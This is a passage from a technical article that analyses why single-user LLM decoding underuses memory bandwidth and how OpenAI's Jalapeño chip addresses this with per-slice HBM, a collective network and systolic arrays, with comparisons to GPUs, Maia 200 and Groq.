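According to zartbot, systems built around the B300 usually reach at most 100 to 200 tokens per second per user, about a tenth of OpenAI's ceiling for them. Jalapeño also runs well below its own ceiling, reaching 694 tokens per second in OpenAI's tests on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights.

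*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) reports more controlled measurements of single-user decoding speed on four Nvidia GPUs. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, at a context of 2,048 tokens. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| GPU | Peak bandwidth | Share of peak used | Bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 81% | 243 GB/s |
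| L40S | 864 GB/s | 72% | 625 GB/s |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 31% | 634 GB/s |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 27% | 905 GB/s |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's peak bandwidth but used less than four times as much. The A100 gained almost nothing over the L40S. Fixed delays produce exactly this pattern. If a step must move $S$ bytes at a peak bandwidth $B$, and also includes a delay $t_0$ during which no data moves, then

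$$\text{share of peak bandwidth used} = \frac{S/B}{t_0 + S/B}$$

An H100 needs 3 microseconds to transfer a 10-megabyte matrix. If the step also includes a 3-microsecond delay, the memory is busy half the time. At Jalapeño's 15.4 terabytes per second, the transfer takes only 0.65 microseconds, so with the same delay the memory would be busy 18 per cent of the time. The step would be 1.6 times faster with 4.6 times the bandwidth.

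Chen also tested one cause of the delay directly. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the host processor normally launches one at a time. A feature called CUDA Graphs records the series and replays it with a single launch. It made decoding 1.26 times faster on the H100 but only 1.03 times faster on the L4, as expected if launch delays matter more when the memory is fast.

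Launches explain less than a third of the H100's shortfall, though Chen attributes all of it to them. Cutting launch overhead reduced the time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, while reading the weights and cache at full speed would take about 4. On the L4, where launches hardly matter, the share of bandwidth used with another model, Mistral-7B, still fell from 74 to 35 per cent as the context grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The attention software may have read the KV cache inefficiently.

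Chen ran the models in ordinary PyTorch, which is slower than the software companies use to serve models. Better software narrows the gap but does not close it. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, found that two popular serving engines used at most half of an H100's bandwidth when generating a single sequence. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, measured 32 per cent on four H100s serving a batch of 32. In their tests of single matrix multiplications, the H100 reached full bandwidth only when the data exceeded about a gigabyte, and most matrices in a language model are far smaller. Adiletta and colleagues were arguing for their own chip design, but their figure is in line with the others.

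### Waiting as a third limit

Comparing the number of operations with the number of bytes moved allows for only two limits on speed, arithmetic and memory bandwidth. In zartbot's reading, OpenAI's slide adds a third state, "stalled", in which neither is fully used because the arithmetic units and the memory system are both waiting.

For example, Adiletta and colleagues mention a matrix of 168 million weights in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 84 megabytes. If eight Jalapeños share it, each can read its part from memory in 0.68 microseconds and do the arithmetic in about 3 nanoseconds. But first the chips must combine their results from the previous step, for which Davies and colleagues allow 0.2 microseconds in a group of fewer than 16 chips. The first bytes then take about 0.3 microseconds to arrive, if Jalapeño's memory responds about as fast as a GPU's. The whole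 step takes 1.18 microseconds. Memory is busy for 58 per cent of that time and the arithmetic units for 0.3 per cent.

Splitting the matrix across 128 chips cuts the transfer to 0.04 microseconds, but Davies and colleagues allow 1.5 microseconds for combining results in a group this large. The step now takes 1.84 microseconds, longer than before despite sixteen times the bandwidth, and the memory is busy only 2 per cent of the time. The delay figures are for other hardware because OpenAI has not published Jalapeño's.

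A chip can avoid some waiting by requesting weights before it needs them. This works for layers that every token uses. But the chip can't identify which experts to fetch until the router has run, and the router needs the previous layer's result.

Davies and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole model. They take the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, then add the delays that nothing overlaps:

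$$T_{\text{token}} = \max(T_{\text{arithmetic}},\, T_{\text{memory}}) + T_{\text{exposed}}$$

They estimate that 128 chips, each with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, would generate 776 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 3 405B with a short context, or one token every 1.29 milliseconds. They assume three collectives per layer at 1.5 microseconds each, which over the model's 126 layers takes 0.57 milliseconds, or 44 per cent of the total. By the same formula, raising each chip's bandwidth to 18 terabytes per second would cut the time per token to about 0.73 milliseconds, so 4.5 times the bandwidth would give about 1.8 times the speed. They conclude that a collective must take about a microsecond or less, or the extra bandwidth is wasted. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes near-perfect prefetching and no software overhead.

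### How GPUs hide latency

GPU designers have always accepted slow responses from memory and had the chip do other work while it waits. Each core keeps many groups of 32 threads, called warps, ready to run. When one warp requests data, the core switches to another whose data has already arrived. Every request still takes just as long, but with enough warps the core stays busy.

To run at full speed, a chip must keep an amount of data in transit equal to its memory bandwidth multiplied by the latency. A B200 has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and takes about 290 nanoseconds to read from nearby memory, so it must keep about 2.3 megabytes in transit. When the 84-megabyte matrix is split 128 ways, each chip's share is only 0.66 megabytes. Even if the GPU requested its whole share at once, the transfer would end before the memory reached its full rate.

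Large batches help because different users' tokens do not depend on one another. While one group's tokens wait for a collective, the chip can work on another group's. Larger batches also take longer to compute, which gives the chip more time to fetch the next weights. With a single user, the chip has no other work to switch to, because each layer needs the result of the one before. zartbot compares the problem to finishing a single thread as fast as possible, which designers of ordinary processors have worked on for decades.

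### Long paths and contention

In a unified memory system, every core can read every address, and the hardware decides where data goes. Nvidia GPUs have a large shared cache, the L2, between the cores and the HBM. Since the A100, Nvidia has split this cache into two halves, each attached to part of the memory. On Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300, the halves are on separate dies. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* that the hardware spreads data between the halves in 4-kilobyte pieces, so on average about half of a core's requests go to the half farther from it.

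Their measurements of the H200 and B200 are below, in clock cycles. The figures for the H20, from the same generation as the H200, come from *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026).

| GPU | L2 cache, near | L2 cache, far | HBM, near | HBM, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 276 | 446 | 530–570 | 700–750 |
| H200 | 309 | 466 | 490 | 655 |
| B200 | 364 | 725 | 552 | 920 |

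Reaching the far side takes about 160 to 170 extra cycles on the older chips and 368 on the B200. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured an extra delay of 193 nanoseconds for an HBM read on the closely related B300. This matches the B200 figure at a clock speed of 1.9 gigahertz. At that speed, a near read takes about 290 nanoseconds and a far one about 480.

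An undivided cache isn't necessarily better than a split one. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) compares the H100's split cache with the undivided cache in a smaller Blackwell chip, the GB203. A read on the H100 took about 273 cycles for small amounts of data and about 508 once the data filled both halves, while a read on the GB203 took about 358. Splitting the cache seems to make near reads faster and far reads slower, though the two chips also differ in other ways.

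Contention adds delay separately from distance. When many cores send requests along the same path, the requests queue, and they can wait longer than the transfer takes. Wang and colleagues found that a core reading a long stream of data from the far die got only 73 per cent of the bandwidth available from its own die. The GPU also copies far data into the near half of the cache, so some data is stored twice. Fan and colleagues found that this duplication left only about 65 per cent of the cache on the H200 and B200 effectively usable.

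These overheads explain only a small part of a tenfold shortfall. When Fan and colleagues rearranged data so that cores read mostly from their own side, the best speedup was 1.22x. Wang and colleagues got a 1.37x speedup for matrix multiplications on data that stayed in the cache, but no consistent gain for attention. Both experiments shortened the data's path but kept the cache in it, so they don't measure how much time a simpler memory system would save.

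### Fences and network access

When cores share a calculation, one core's output becomes another's input, and the second core must not read it before it is ready. A memory fence prevents this by making a core wait until its earlier writes are visible to the others. A global fence covers the whole chip or several chips. GPU cores run independently and finish at unpredictable times, so the hardware has to check whether each one has finished, and the fast cores wait for the slowest.

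In a model with 61 layers and three synchronisation steps per layer, each extra microsecond of waiting per step adds 0.18 milliseconds to the time between tokens. By comparison, reading a trillion 4-bit weights on 128 Jalapeños would take only 0.25 milliseconds.

Distance also slows coordination. Wang and colleagues ran collectives 1.5 times as fast when they confined the work to cores on one die. Spreading the work over a similar number of cores across both dies gave no gain, so the speedup came from where the cores were rather than from using fewer of them.

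The last cause OpenAI gives is centralised access to the network. On many systems, a core can't send data to another chip directly, so it hands the request to a shared copy engine or network card that serves the cores in turn. zartbot adds that the network hardware often can't notify the receiving core directly when data arrives, so it writes the notice to the GPU's main memory, which the core has to keep checking. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published how much delay this or any of its other causes adds.

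### The case for unified memory

Unified memory makes a GPU much easier to program, because the programmer can treat it as one large processor with one large memory while the hardware balances the load. Placing data by hand can make a program slower. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a large copy within the GPU ran about 47 per cent slower when they kept its data on one die, because it lost the bandwidth of the other. Fan and colleagues saw a 10 per cent gain become a 22 per cent loss when they ignored that one side of their B200 had 70 working cores and the other 78.

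At large batch sizes the latency matters little, because the GPU has plenty of other work to do while it waits. TechRadar reported that the GB300 has higher peak throughput per package than Jalapeño, which is consistent with this. Even zartbot, a persistent critic of Nvidia's designs, thinks a general-purpose memory system was the right choice for its time. Jalapeño instead gives each core slice its own portion of the HBM, which leaves more of the data placement to software.

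Better software can also recover some of the lost speed on GPUs. TileRT, a program that Shan, Nishball and Quilici tested, compiles the whole decode phase into a single kernel that stays on the GPU, which eliminates the gaps between kernels. On GLM-5.1 with 8-bit weights, eight B200s running TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user, while the fastest conventional system at that precision reached 114. TileRT can serve only one request at a time on each server and supports few models. It also used no more than about 22 per cent of the available bandwidth. The full bandwidth of those eight GPUs would allow roughly 1,500 tokens per second.

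## Memory slices and the two on-chip networks

OpenAI divided Jalapeño's cores into 64 core slices and gave each its own slice of the HBM. A core can read its own slice's memory faster than the rest of the memory. Tom's Hardware, which reported the count of 64, calls the design "NUMA-style", after non-uniform memory access.

The term comes from servers. In a server with two processors, each usually has its own memory, and a core that needs data from the other processor's memory fetches it over a slower link. *NUMA-Torch* (2026) describes software that runs language models on such servers by putting each part of the weights in one processor's memory and running the matching part of the computation on that processor's cores. Jalapeño uses the same approach inside a single package.

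A large GPU's memory is both unified, because all cores share one set of addresses, and non-uniform, because access time depends on where the data is. *Characterizing LLM Kernel Access and Memory Interaction in Multi-Partition NUMA GPUs* (Joo, Puthoor and colleagues, 2026) examines AMD's MI300X, which has four partitions, each with its own cores and HBM. By default, the hardware assigns 4-kilobyte pages of data to the four partitions in turn, and assigns work the same way. As a result, only about a quarter of reads are local, and the programmer can't tell which ones.

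AMD offers a mode that makes each compute die look like a separate GPU with its own memory. Programmers then control where data goes, but they lose the single set of addresses and must handle communication between dies as they would between separate GPUs. Jalapeño also exposes the division to software, but adds a dedicated network to keep the overhead of communication between the parts low.

### What each slice gets

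OpenAI has published totals for the whole chip only. Dividing them by 64 gives these averages:

| | Whole chip | Average per slice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 216 GiB | 3.4 GiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 240 GB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 0.21 PFLOP/s |

The six memory stacks have 192 channels in total, so each of the 64 slices could have exactly three. If three stacks sit along each long side of the die, each side has 96 channels for 32 slices. Each stack's 32 channels can't be divided evenly into threes, so four slices would have to draw on two neighbouring stacks. This is an inference from the channel and slice counts.

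Dividing the memory into 64 slices leaves the transfer time unchanged, because each slice has a 64th of the bandwidth and a 64th of the data to read. Any gain in speed has to come from a shorter wait for the first byte and less queueing along the way.

Fan and colleagues found that when a core in Nvidia's B200 read from nearby HBM, about two-thirds of the delay came from reaching the L2 cache and returning, and the other third from going on to the memory. A core with a direct path to its own HBM could avoid part of that two-thirds, but not all of it, because checking the core's own cache and crossing the die also take time. OpenAI has not published the latency of a local read, so the size of the saving is unknown.

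### Is there a shared cache?

On an Nvidia GPU, each core has its own first-level (L1) cache, and the cores share a second-level (L2) cache. zartbot says Jalapeño has no L2.

The chip probably has no L2 cache. Shan and colleagues describe an L1 cache in each core and a "minimal memory hierarchy", and neither they nor ServeTheHome's account of the slides mentions a second level. A cache shared by all 64 slices would also bring back the contended common path that OpenAI criticized in its talk. But nobody quotes OpenAI as saying that the chip has no L2, and a second-level cache private to each slice would be consistent with everything published so far.

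A shared cache does little for weights during decode. The chip uses each weight once per pass, and before the next pass it reads gigabytes of other data, which would push that weight out of any cache that fits on a die. The cache is more useful for data that several cores read at about the same time, such as the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. It also reduces the effect of poor data placement, because the second core to request distant data may be able to get it from a closer copy. Jalapeño has no shared L2, so its software has to explicitly send shared data to the cores that need it, and poor placement can slow the chip more.

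### Two networks for two kinds of traffic

The collective network carries the common exchanges between core slices, such as adding up partial results. According to Shan and colleagues, it also handles synchronisation between slices. The general network-on-chip carries everything else, including traffic to and from other chips. OpenAI has not published the bandwidth, latency or wiring of either network, or listed the operations that the collective network supports.

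A general network must be able to deliver a message from any sender to any receiver at any time. Each message carries an address, circuits at each junction choose its next step, and messages that need the same wire have to queue. But when 64 slices add up their results, the senders, receivers and message sizes are known in advance, so a network built for that pattern can leave out most of the addressing and routing.

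Separate wires also keep short, urgent messages from getting stuck behind long ones. On a shared 240-gigabyte-per-second link, a 16-kilobyte partial result queued behind a one-megabyte transfer would wait about 4 microseconds, longer than the chip needs to read a typical weight matrix.

A collective can also replace a memory fence, where GPU cores wait before reading one another's results. If the network delivers the sum, a complete result arrives only after every slice has finished its part.

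Microsoft's Maia 200 chip also has two networks, but one carries data and the other carries control signals (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026, *Maia 200*). Collectives share the data network with other transfers, and software can give urgent transfers priority. This is more flexible than OpenAI's design, in which the collective network sits idle whenever the slices have nothing to combine.

### A matrix-vector product on 64 slices

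A tiny example shows how slices can share a multiplication. Suppose the chip has to multiply a two-by-two matrix by the vector (5, 6):

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 6\end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 3\end{pmatrix} + 6\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5\\ 15\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}12\\ 24\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}17\\ 39\end{pmatrix}$$

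One slice stores the first column and the number 5, and another stores the second column and the number 6. The first slice computes the partial result (5, 15), and the second computes (12, 24). They need to communicate only to add these two results.

The same method works for a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which takes up 33.6 megabytes at 4 bits per weight:

1. When the software loads the model, it stores 128 columns of the matrix, or 0.52 megabytes, in each HBM slice.
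2. When the calculation starts, each core slice already holds the 128 input numbers that match its columns, because the previous layer left them there.
3. Each core slice reads its columns from its own HBM slice, which takes 2.2 microseconds at 240 gigabytes per second, and multiplies them by its input numbers as they arrive. This gives it a partial sum for each of the 8,192 outputs.
4. The collective network adds the 64 sets of partial sums and leaves 128 finished outputs in each slice, ready for the next matrix.

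| Data | Amount | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 33.6 MB | From each HBM slice to its own core slice |
| Input vector | 16 KB | None, already in place |
| Partial sums | 1.05 MB | Across the chip, on the collective network |
| Finished outputs | 16 KB | None, each slice keeps its share |

The amounts are based on an assumed size of 16 bits for each input, partial sum and output. The data that crosses the chip is about 3 per cent of the data that stays local.

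The software can also divide the matrix by rows. Each slice then needs the whole input vector but produces 128 finished outputs, so there is nothing to add up. If the software divides one matrix by rows and the next by columns, the outputs of the first are already in the slices that need them as inputs for the second. The pair then needs only two exchanges, one before the first matrix and one after the second.

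The share of each step that the memory is busy depends on the speed of the collective. If adding the partial sums takes 0.2 microseconds, the memory is busy for 92 per cent of the step, and if it takes 1 microsecond, 69 per cent. When eight chips share the same matrix, each reads its part in 0.27 microseconds, and the shares fall to 58 and 21 per cent, not counting the time the chips take to combine their results. Shan and colleagues point out that the chip can overlap this kind of communication with computation, for example by adding up the first half of the outputs while the slices work on the second half. The last part of the sum still can't start until the slices have finished.

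### Attention with a divided KV cache

Models run attention as several parallel calculations called heads. In Llama 3 8B, one of the models Joo and colleagues analysed, 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. At 16 bits per number, each token adds 4,096 bytes to the KV cache in every layer. An 8,192-token conversation therefore needs 33.6 megabytes per layer, which is by coincidence the same size as the matrix above.

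The software can spread the conversation over the slices, with the keys and values of 128 tokens in each. To process a new token, the chip sends its query to all 64 slices, and each slice $k$ compares the query with its own keys. If token $i$ gets the score $s_i$ and has the value vector $v_i$, the slice computes a total weight and an average:

$$Z_k = \sum_{i \in k} e^{s_i}, \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{i \in k} e^{s_i} v_i$$

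The slices then combine their averages, weighted by their totals:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_k Z_k\, a_k}{\sum_k Z_k}$$

This gives the same output as computing attention over the whole conversation in one place. Real software works with the logarithm of $Z_k$, because $e^{s_i}$ can become too large to store. The keys and values stay in their slices, and for each head a slice sends only its average, a list of 128 numbers, and its total. At 32 bits per number, the 64 slices together send 1.06 megabytes, again about 3 per cent of the data they read.

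Dividing the cache by head as well reduces the traffic further. If eight slices share each set of keys and values, each slice holds 1,024 tokens of one set and handles four query heads instead of 32. Each slice still reads the same amount of data as before, but the partial results for the whole chip shrink to 0.13 megabytes, and each sum combines results from eight slices instead of 64.

DeepSeek's models are harder to divide. They compress the cache to 576 numbers per token in each layer, and all 128 query heads use the same compressed data. At 8 bits per number, 8,192 tokens take up 4.7 megabytes per layer. But in the serving software that Joo and colleagues examined, each part of a divided conversation produces 2,052 bytes of partial results per head. With 64 parts and 128 heads, the partial results total 16.8 megabytes, more than three times the size of the cache. They are smaller than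 the cache only when the conversation is longer than about 29,000 tokens.

The software can avoid this by spreading a short conversation over fewer slices or, when there are many users, by giving each slice different users' caches. It can also divide the heads among chips. With 32 chips, each would handle four heads and produce only 0.5 megabytes of partial results, but every chip would need its own copy of the cache. OpenAI has not said which method it uses, but it found one that works, since its DeepSeek R1 tests reached 700 tokens per second for a single user.

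### Uneven experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights a token will need can't be predicted in advance. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or about 22 megabytes at 4 bits per weight. If the software stored a whole expert in one HBM slice, a token that needed it would wait 92 microseconds for that slice to read the weights while other slices sat idle.

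Spreading every expert over all 64 slices cuts the reading time to 1.4 microseconds and divides the work equally among the slices, whichever experts the router picks. But each expert then needs its own exchanges between slices, and each slice gets strips of the matrices only 32 numbers wide. The method therefore depends on a matrix unit that handles narrow shapes efficiently.

The software should also move tokens to the experts, because a token's vector is 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per value, about 1,500 times smaller than an expert.

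Spreading experts over slices doesn't correct an imbalance between chips. If different chips hold different experts, a chip with a popular expert receives more tokens, and the others wait for it at the end of the layer. This traffic is also irregular and travels over the general network-on-chip and out to other chips, so the collective network can't speed up the whole exchange.

### Conversations of different lengths

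Storing each user's KV cache in a single slice avoids communication, but is slow when conversations differ in length. Suppose 64 users of Llama 3 8B have one slice each, and one user's conversation has 25,000 tokens while the others have 2,000 each. Reading the cache for one layer takes 34 microseconds in most slices and 426 in the slice with the long conversation, so the whole batch takes 426. If the software spread all the conversations evenly over the slices, each layer would take 40 microseconds, plus the time to merge the results.

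Capacity is also a limit. Each token takes up 131 kilobytes across the model's 32 layers, so an average slice can hold at most 27,600 tokens, even with no weights in it. The software has to divide longer conversations among slices in any case.

Conversations also grow as the model answers, and they end at unpredictable times. The software must choose a slice for each new token's keys and values, and finished conversations free different amounts of space in each slice, so one slice could fill up while others still have room. A sensible policy might be to keep each short conversation in one slice and spread long ones across several. The software would have to make these decisions while the chip is running, whereas it can place the weights once, when it loads the model.

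### Data that every slice needs

During decode, shared data is usually small enough to copy. A vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes 16 kilobytes, so 64 copies take about a megabyte. Joo and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a GPU with four partitions, where copying a layer's inputs to every partition took 128 kilobytes, while the weights took 86 megabytes.

Prefill is more demanding. For the same 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, 1,000 tokens need about 10 microseconds of arithmetic at Jalapeño's peak rate. At 4 bits per number, their input vectors take up 4.1 megabytes. If the software divides the matrix by rows, every slice must receive all 4.1 megabytes in those 10 microseconds. That requires 410 gigabytes per second, 1.7 times the bandwidth of the slice's own memory. Dividing the matrix by both rows and columns would reduce the load, but the network would still have to move a lot of data.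 This is probably why OpenAI gave the collective network the high bandwidth that Shan and colleagues describe, as well as low latency.

If the network could copy a message along the way, the sender would only have to send it once. Maia 200's data network can do this, but OpenAI has not said whether Jalapeño's can.

### Good and bad placement

Careful placement is practical because most of a language model's memory accesses are predictable. Every request uses the same matrices in the same order. Xu and colleagues call this kind of program "data oblivious", meaning that a few parameters known before it runs determine which addresses it will read. They list mixture-of-experts routing and changing batches among the exceptions, which are also the hard cases for Jalapeño.

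Good placement keeps data near the cores that use it and gives every slice the same amount of work. Each collective finishes only when the slowest slice does, so if one slice has 10 per cent more data to read than the average, the whole step takes 10 per cent longer. Disabled memory channels make this harder. If each slice normally has three channels and one slice loses a channel, its bandwidth drops to 160 gigabytes per second. With equal shares of data, the chip would then take 1.5 times as long to read a matrix. To avoid this, the software would have to give that slice a third less data than the others.

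The best measurements of how much bad placement slows operations come from GPUs. Joo and colleagues simulated a GPU with four partitions, first with the default placement and then with an ideal link that made remote data as fast to reach as local data. The table shows how much longer each operation took with the default placement.

| Operation | Time with default placement, relative to the ideal |
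|---|---|
| Multiplying by a weight matrix, decode | 1.72× |
| Attention, decode | 1.45–1.79× |
| Experts, four tokens with the same choices | 1.05× |
| Experts, four tokens with different choices | 1.32× |
| Attention, prefill | 1.09× |

Prefill hardly slows down because it spends most of its time on arithmetic, but decode slows down a lot, even though a quarter of the reads are still local. If Jalapeño's software scattered data at random over 64 slices, only one read in 64 would be local. Nearly all the memory traffic would then cross the general network-on-chip, which OpenAI probably didn't size for that load. The slowdown would almost certainly be larger than on the simulated GPU.

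In practice, nobody would scatter the data at random, but a new model might start with a mediocre layout. Such a model would run acceptably on a GPU from the start, but might run poorly on Jalapeño until someone found a better layout. To address this, OpenAI makes placement explicit in the programming language and lets AI search for good layouts. The company concedes that each new model family still needs its own optimizations.

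### Maia 200 and Groq

Microsoft's Maia 200 also keeps data close to the cores, but on the compute die. Xu and colleagues describe four clusters of nine or ten tiles, each tile with its own matrix unit and at least 3 MiB of fast memory. Software decides what goes into these memories. Xu and colleagues chose this over caches, whose extra circuitry they say adds 30 to 35 per cent in area and energy. All four clusters share the HBM and reach it through the same network.

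Maia 200's results suggest that control over on-chip memory is not enough to use the HBM fully. In tests on more than 6,000 matrix sizes, multiplications limited by memory reached at most 51 to 56 per cent of peak bandwidth, depending on the number format. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the matrices. The shared route to the HBM may also contribute, but they did not test that. They also report 2,434 tokens per second for the model Qwen 2.5 7B on one chip, which can't be right for a single user because the weights take up about 14 gigabytes and Maia 200 can read them at most 500 times a second.

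The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia sells alongside its GPUs, uses on-chip memory instead of HBM as its working memory. Each chip has 500 megabytes of it, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, almost ten times Jalapeño's. The chip has no hardware-managed caches. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions, determines where all the data goes and schedules each transfer between chips in advance.

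The drawback is capacity. A rack of 256 LPUs holds 128 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need four racks, while three Jalapeño packages have enough memory for it. Long conversations make the shortage worse. In Nvidia's system, the LPUs run the experts while GPUs keep the KV cache and handle attention, so vectors must travel between them for every token. A Jalapeño slice is far slower than on-chip memory, but it has room for both weights and KV cache, so the same cores can work on both.

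## Inside a core: matrix array, cache and out-of-order units

Each Jalapeño core has three kinds of arithmetic unit, called engines. The matrix engine multiplies matrices. The vector engine applies one instruction to many 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) or 32-bit integers (INT32) at once. The scalar engine works on single 64-bit numbers. Shan and colleagues gave these number formats. ServeTheHome reported from the slides that the engines share a fast local memory. OpenAI has not published how many cores make up a slice.

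### Which engine does what

OpenAI has not said which operations run on which engine either, but most of the assignments can be inferred from the type of operation. The table shows one token's path through a layer of a mixture-of-experts model.

| Step | Likely engine |
|---|---|
| Rescale the token's vector to a standard size | Vector |
| Compute the query, key and value | Matrix |
| Compare the query with all earlier keys | Matrix |
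| Turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to one | Vector |
| Add up the values, using those weights | Matrix |
| Score the experts | Matrix |
| Pick the experts with the highest scores | Vector |
| Work out where the chosen experts are in memory | Scalar |
| Multiply by the experts' matrices | Matrix |
| Apply a simple function to each number between those matrices | Vector |
| Add the result to the token's vector | Vector |

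The scalar engine also counts loop iterations and takes branches. It needs addresses longer than 32 bits, which can reach only 4 GiB. That covers one slice's memory but not the chip's 216 GiB.

Amazon's Trainium has a similar set of engines. *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, an online guide that uses Trainium as its example, describes a "scalar engine" that applies functions to each number separately. In Jalapeño, the vector engine probably applies these functions.

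A core's vector engine also has to be fast enough to keep up with its matrix engine. A core in the third-generation Trainium performs 315 trillion 8-bit matrix operations per second, but only 1.2 trillion vector operations. In an attention head that uses vectors of 128 numbers, the matrix engine needs 256 operations to score each earlier token and another 256 to add in its value. It finishes these 512 operations in the time the vector engine takes for two. Turning a score into a weight takes at least three operations: subtracting the largest score, computing an exponential and adding it to a total. Trainium's scalar engine can take over some of this work, and attention often runs at higher precision, which slows the matrix engine down. But a chip with too little vector capacity can still leave its matrix engine idle during prefill. OpenAI has published no vector rate for Jalapeño.

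### A grid that holds the weights still

An ordinary core keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers, and has to select its inputs from them for every operation. Reiner Pope calculated in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that, with only eight registers, selecting three inputs takes 24 AND gates for each bit of their length, while multiplying by a 4-bit number takes four, so most of the circuit moves data instead of calculating.

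A systolic array avoids this by wiring many multipliers directly to one another. Each cell in the grid multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down. According to SemiAnalysis' *Systolic array*, no intermediate result goes back to memory. In a weight-stationary array, each cell holds one weight while the tokens' numbers stream past it.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which the previous section divided between two slices, also fits on a grid of four cells. The top row holds the weights 1 and 3, and the bottom row holds 2 and 4. A token's first number enters the top row from the left and moves one cell to the right on each clock cycle. Its second number enters the bottom row one cycle later. The table shows two tokens, (5, 6) and (7, 8), passing through.

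| Cycle | Top left, weight 1 | Top right, weight 3 | Bottom left, weight 2 | Bottom right, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×3 = 15 | 5 + 6×2 = 17 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×3 = 21 | 7 + 8×2 = 23 | 15 + 6×4 = 39 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 21 + 8×4 = 53 |

The finished outputs come out of the bottom row: 17 and 39 for the first token, as before, and 23 and 53 for the second. The second token starts one cycle after the first, so the two overlap. In general, $m$ tokens pass through a grid of $r$ rows and $c$ columns in

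$$m + r + c - 2$$

cycles. Here that is four cycles, and the cells are idle half the time. With 1,000 tokens they would be idle only 0.2 per cent of the time.

A matrix larger than the array goes through it in pieces called tiles. Lecture slides from Stanford CS149 (2025) show 32-bit accumulators below the grid that hold the outputs. The array can add the results of further tiles to these outputs until the sum is complete.

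It is fairly safe to say that Jalapeño uses a systolic array, because two sources agree on it. TechInsights infers it from OpenAI's patents. Shan and colleagues state it as a fact after their visit to the lab, and compare the design to Google's TPU. They don't say how they know, but OpenAI's engineers are the obvious source. Tom's Hardware saw a regular pattern in the June photographs that looked like a chip full of systolic arrays, but could not rule out other kinds of matrix unit.

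The array holds each weight only long enough to serve the tokens in the current batch. TechInsights explains the design by saying that the array loads the weights once and keeps them in place, which suits a model that answers billions of queries, but a large model's weights don't all fit in the arrays at once. If each slice has 65,536 multipliers, the power of two that best fits the published peak rate, the whole chip can hold 4.2 million weights in its arrays. A trillion-weight model on 128 chips has 7.8 billion weights per chip, so a pass that uses all of them replaces the contents of the arrays about 1,860 times. Keeping each weight in place during a batch saves a lot of data movement in prefill, when a thousand tokens may use it, and very little in decode for one user.

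### Large and small arrays

No source gives the dimensions of Jalapeño's array. Shan and colleagues say it supports smaller shapes than the TPU's, and contrast it with the very large arrays in TPUs, Trainium and chips from the start-up Etched. Google's first TPU, from 2015, had a single array of 256 by 256 cells, according to *Systolic Arrays*, a set of online notes. The Trainium guide gives no array size, but it lists 79 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each core, which would be consistent with a 128-by-128 array at 2.4 gigahertz.

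One 256-by-256 array has as many cells as 64 arrays of 32 by 32 (65,536), but the two layouts can waste different shares of them. A matrix whose sides are not multiples of the array's sides leaves part of its last tiles empty, and the cells there do no useful work. The table shows the wasted share for matrices from DeepSeek-V3 and from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model whose vectors have 2,880 numbers.

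| Matrix | Waste with 256 × 256 | Waste with 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 expert, 2,048 × 7,168 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS expert, 2,880 × 2,880 | 12% | 0% |
| The GPT-OSS matrix split among eight chips, 360 × 2,880 | 34% | 6% |
| The DeepSeek matrix split among 64 slices, 32 × 7,168 | 88% | 0% |

The last two rows matter most for Jalapeño because its design depends on dividing matrices among many slices and chips, and each division makes the pieces narrower.

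Small batches waste cells in a different way. The weights usually enter the array from one edge, a row per cycle. The array can load one tile while it works on another, as *DIY TPU v1* describes for the first TPU, but loading 256 rows still takes 256 cycles. With a batch of eight tokens, each cell does only eight multiplications in that time, so it is idle 97 per cent of the time. A 32-row array loads in 32 cycles, so its cells are idle 75 per cent of the time.

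A large array may be unable to take in weights as fast as the memory delivers them. In decode, this is a more serious problem than idle cells, which alone matter little because memory bandwidth already limits speed. At 1.70 gigahertz, a slice's share of the HBM bandwidth is about 141 bytes per clock cycle, or 280 4-bit weights. The 256-by-256 array accepts 256 weights per cycle, slightly fewer than the memory can deliver. If a narrow strip fills only 32 of its columns, the array accepts 32 useful weights per cycle, and the slice uses about a ninth of its bandwidth. The 64 small arrays could together accept 2,048 weights per cycle.

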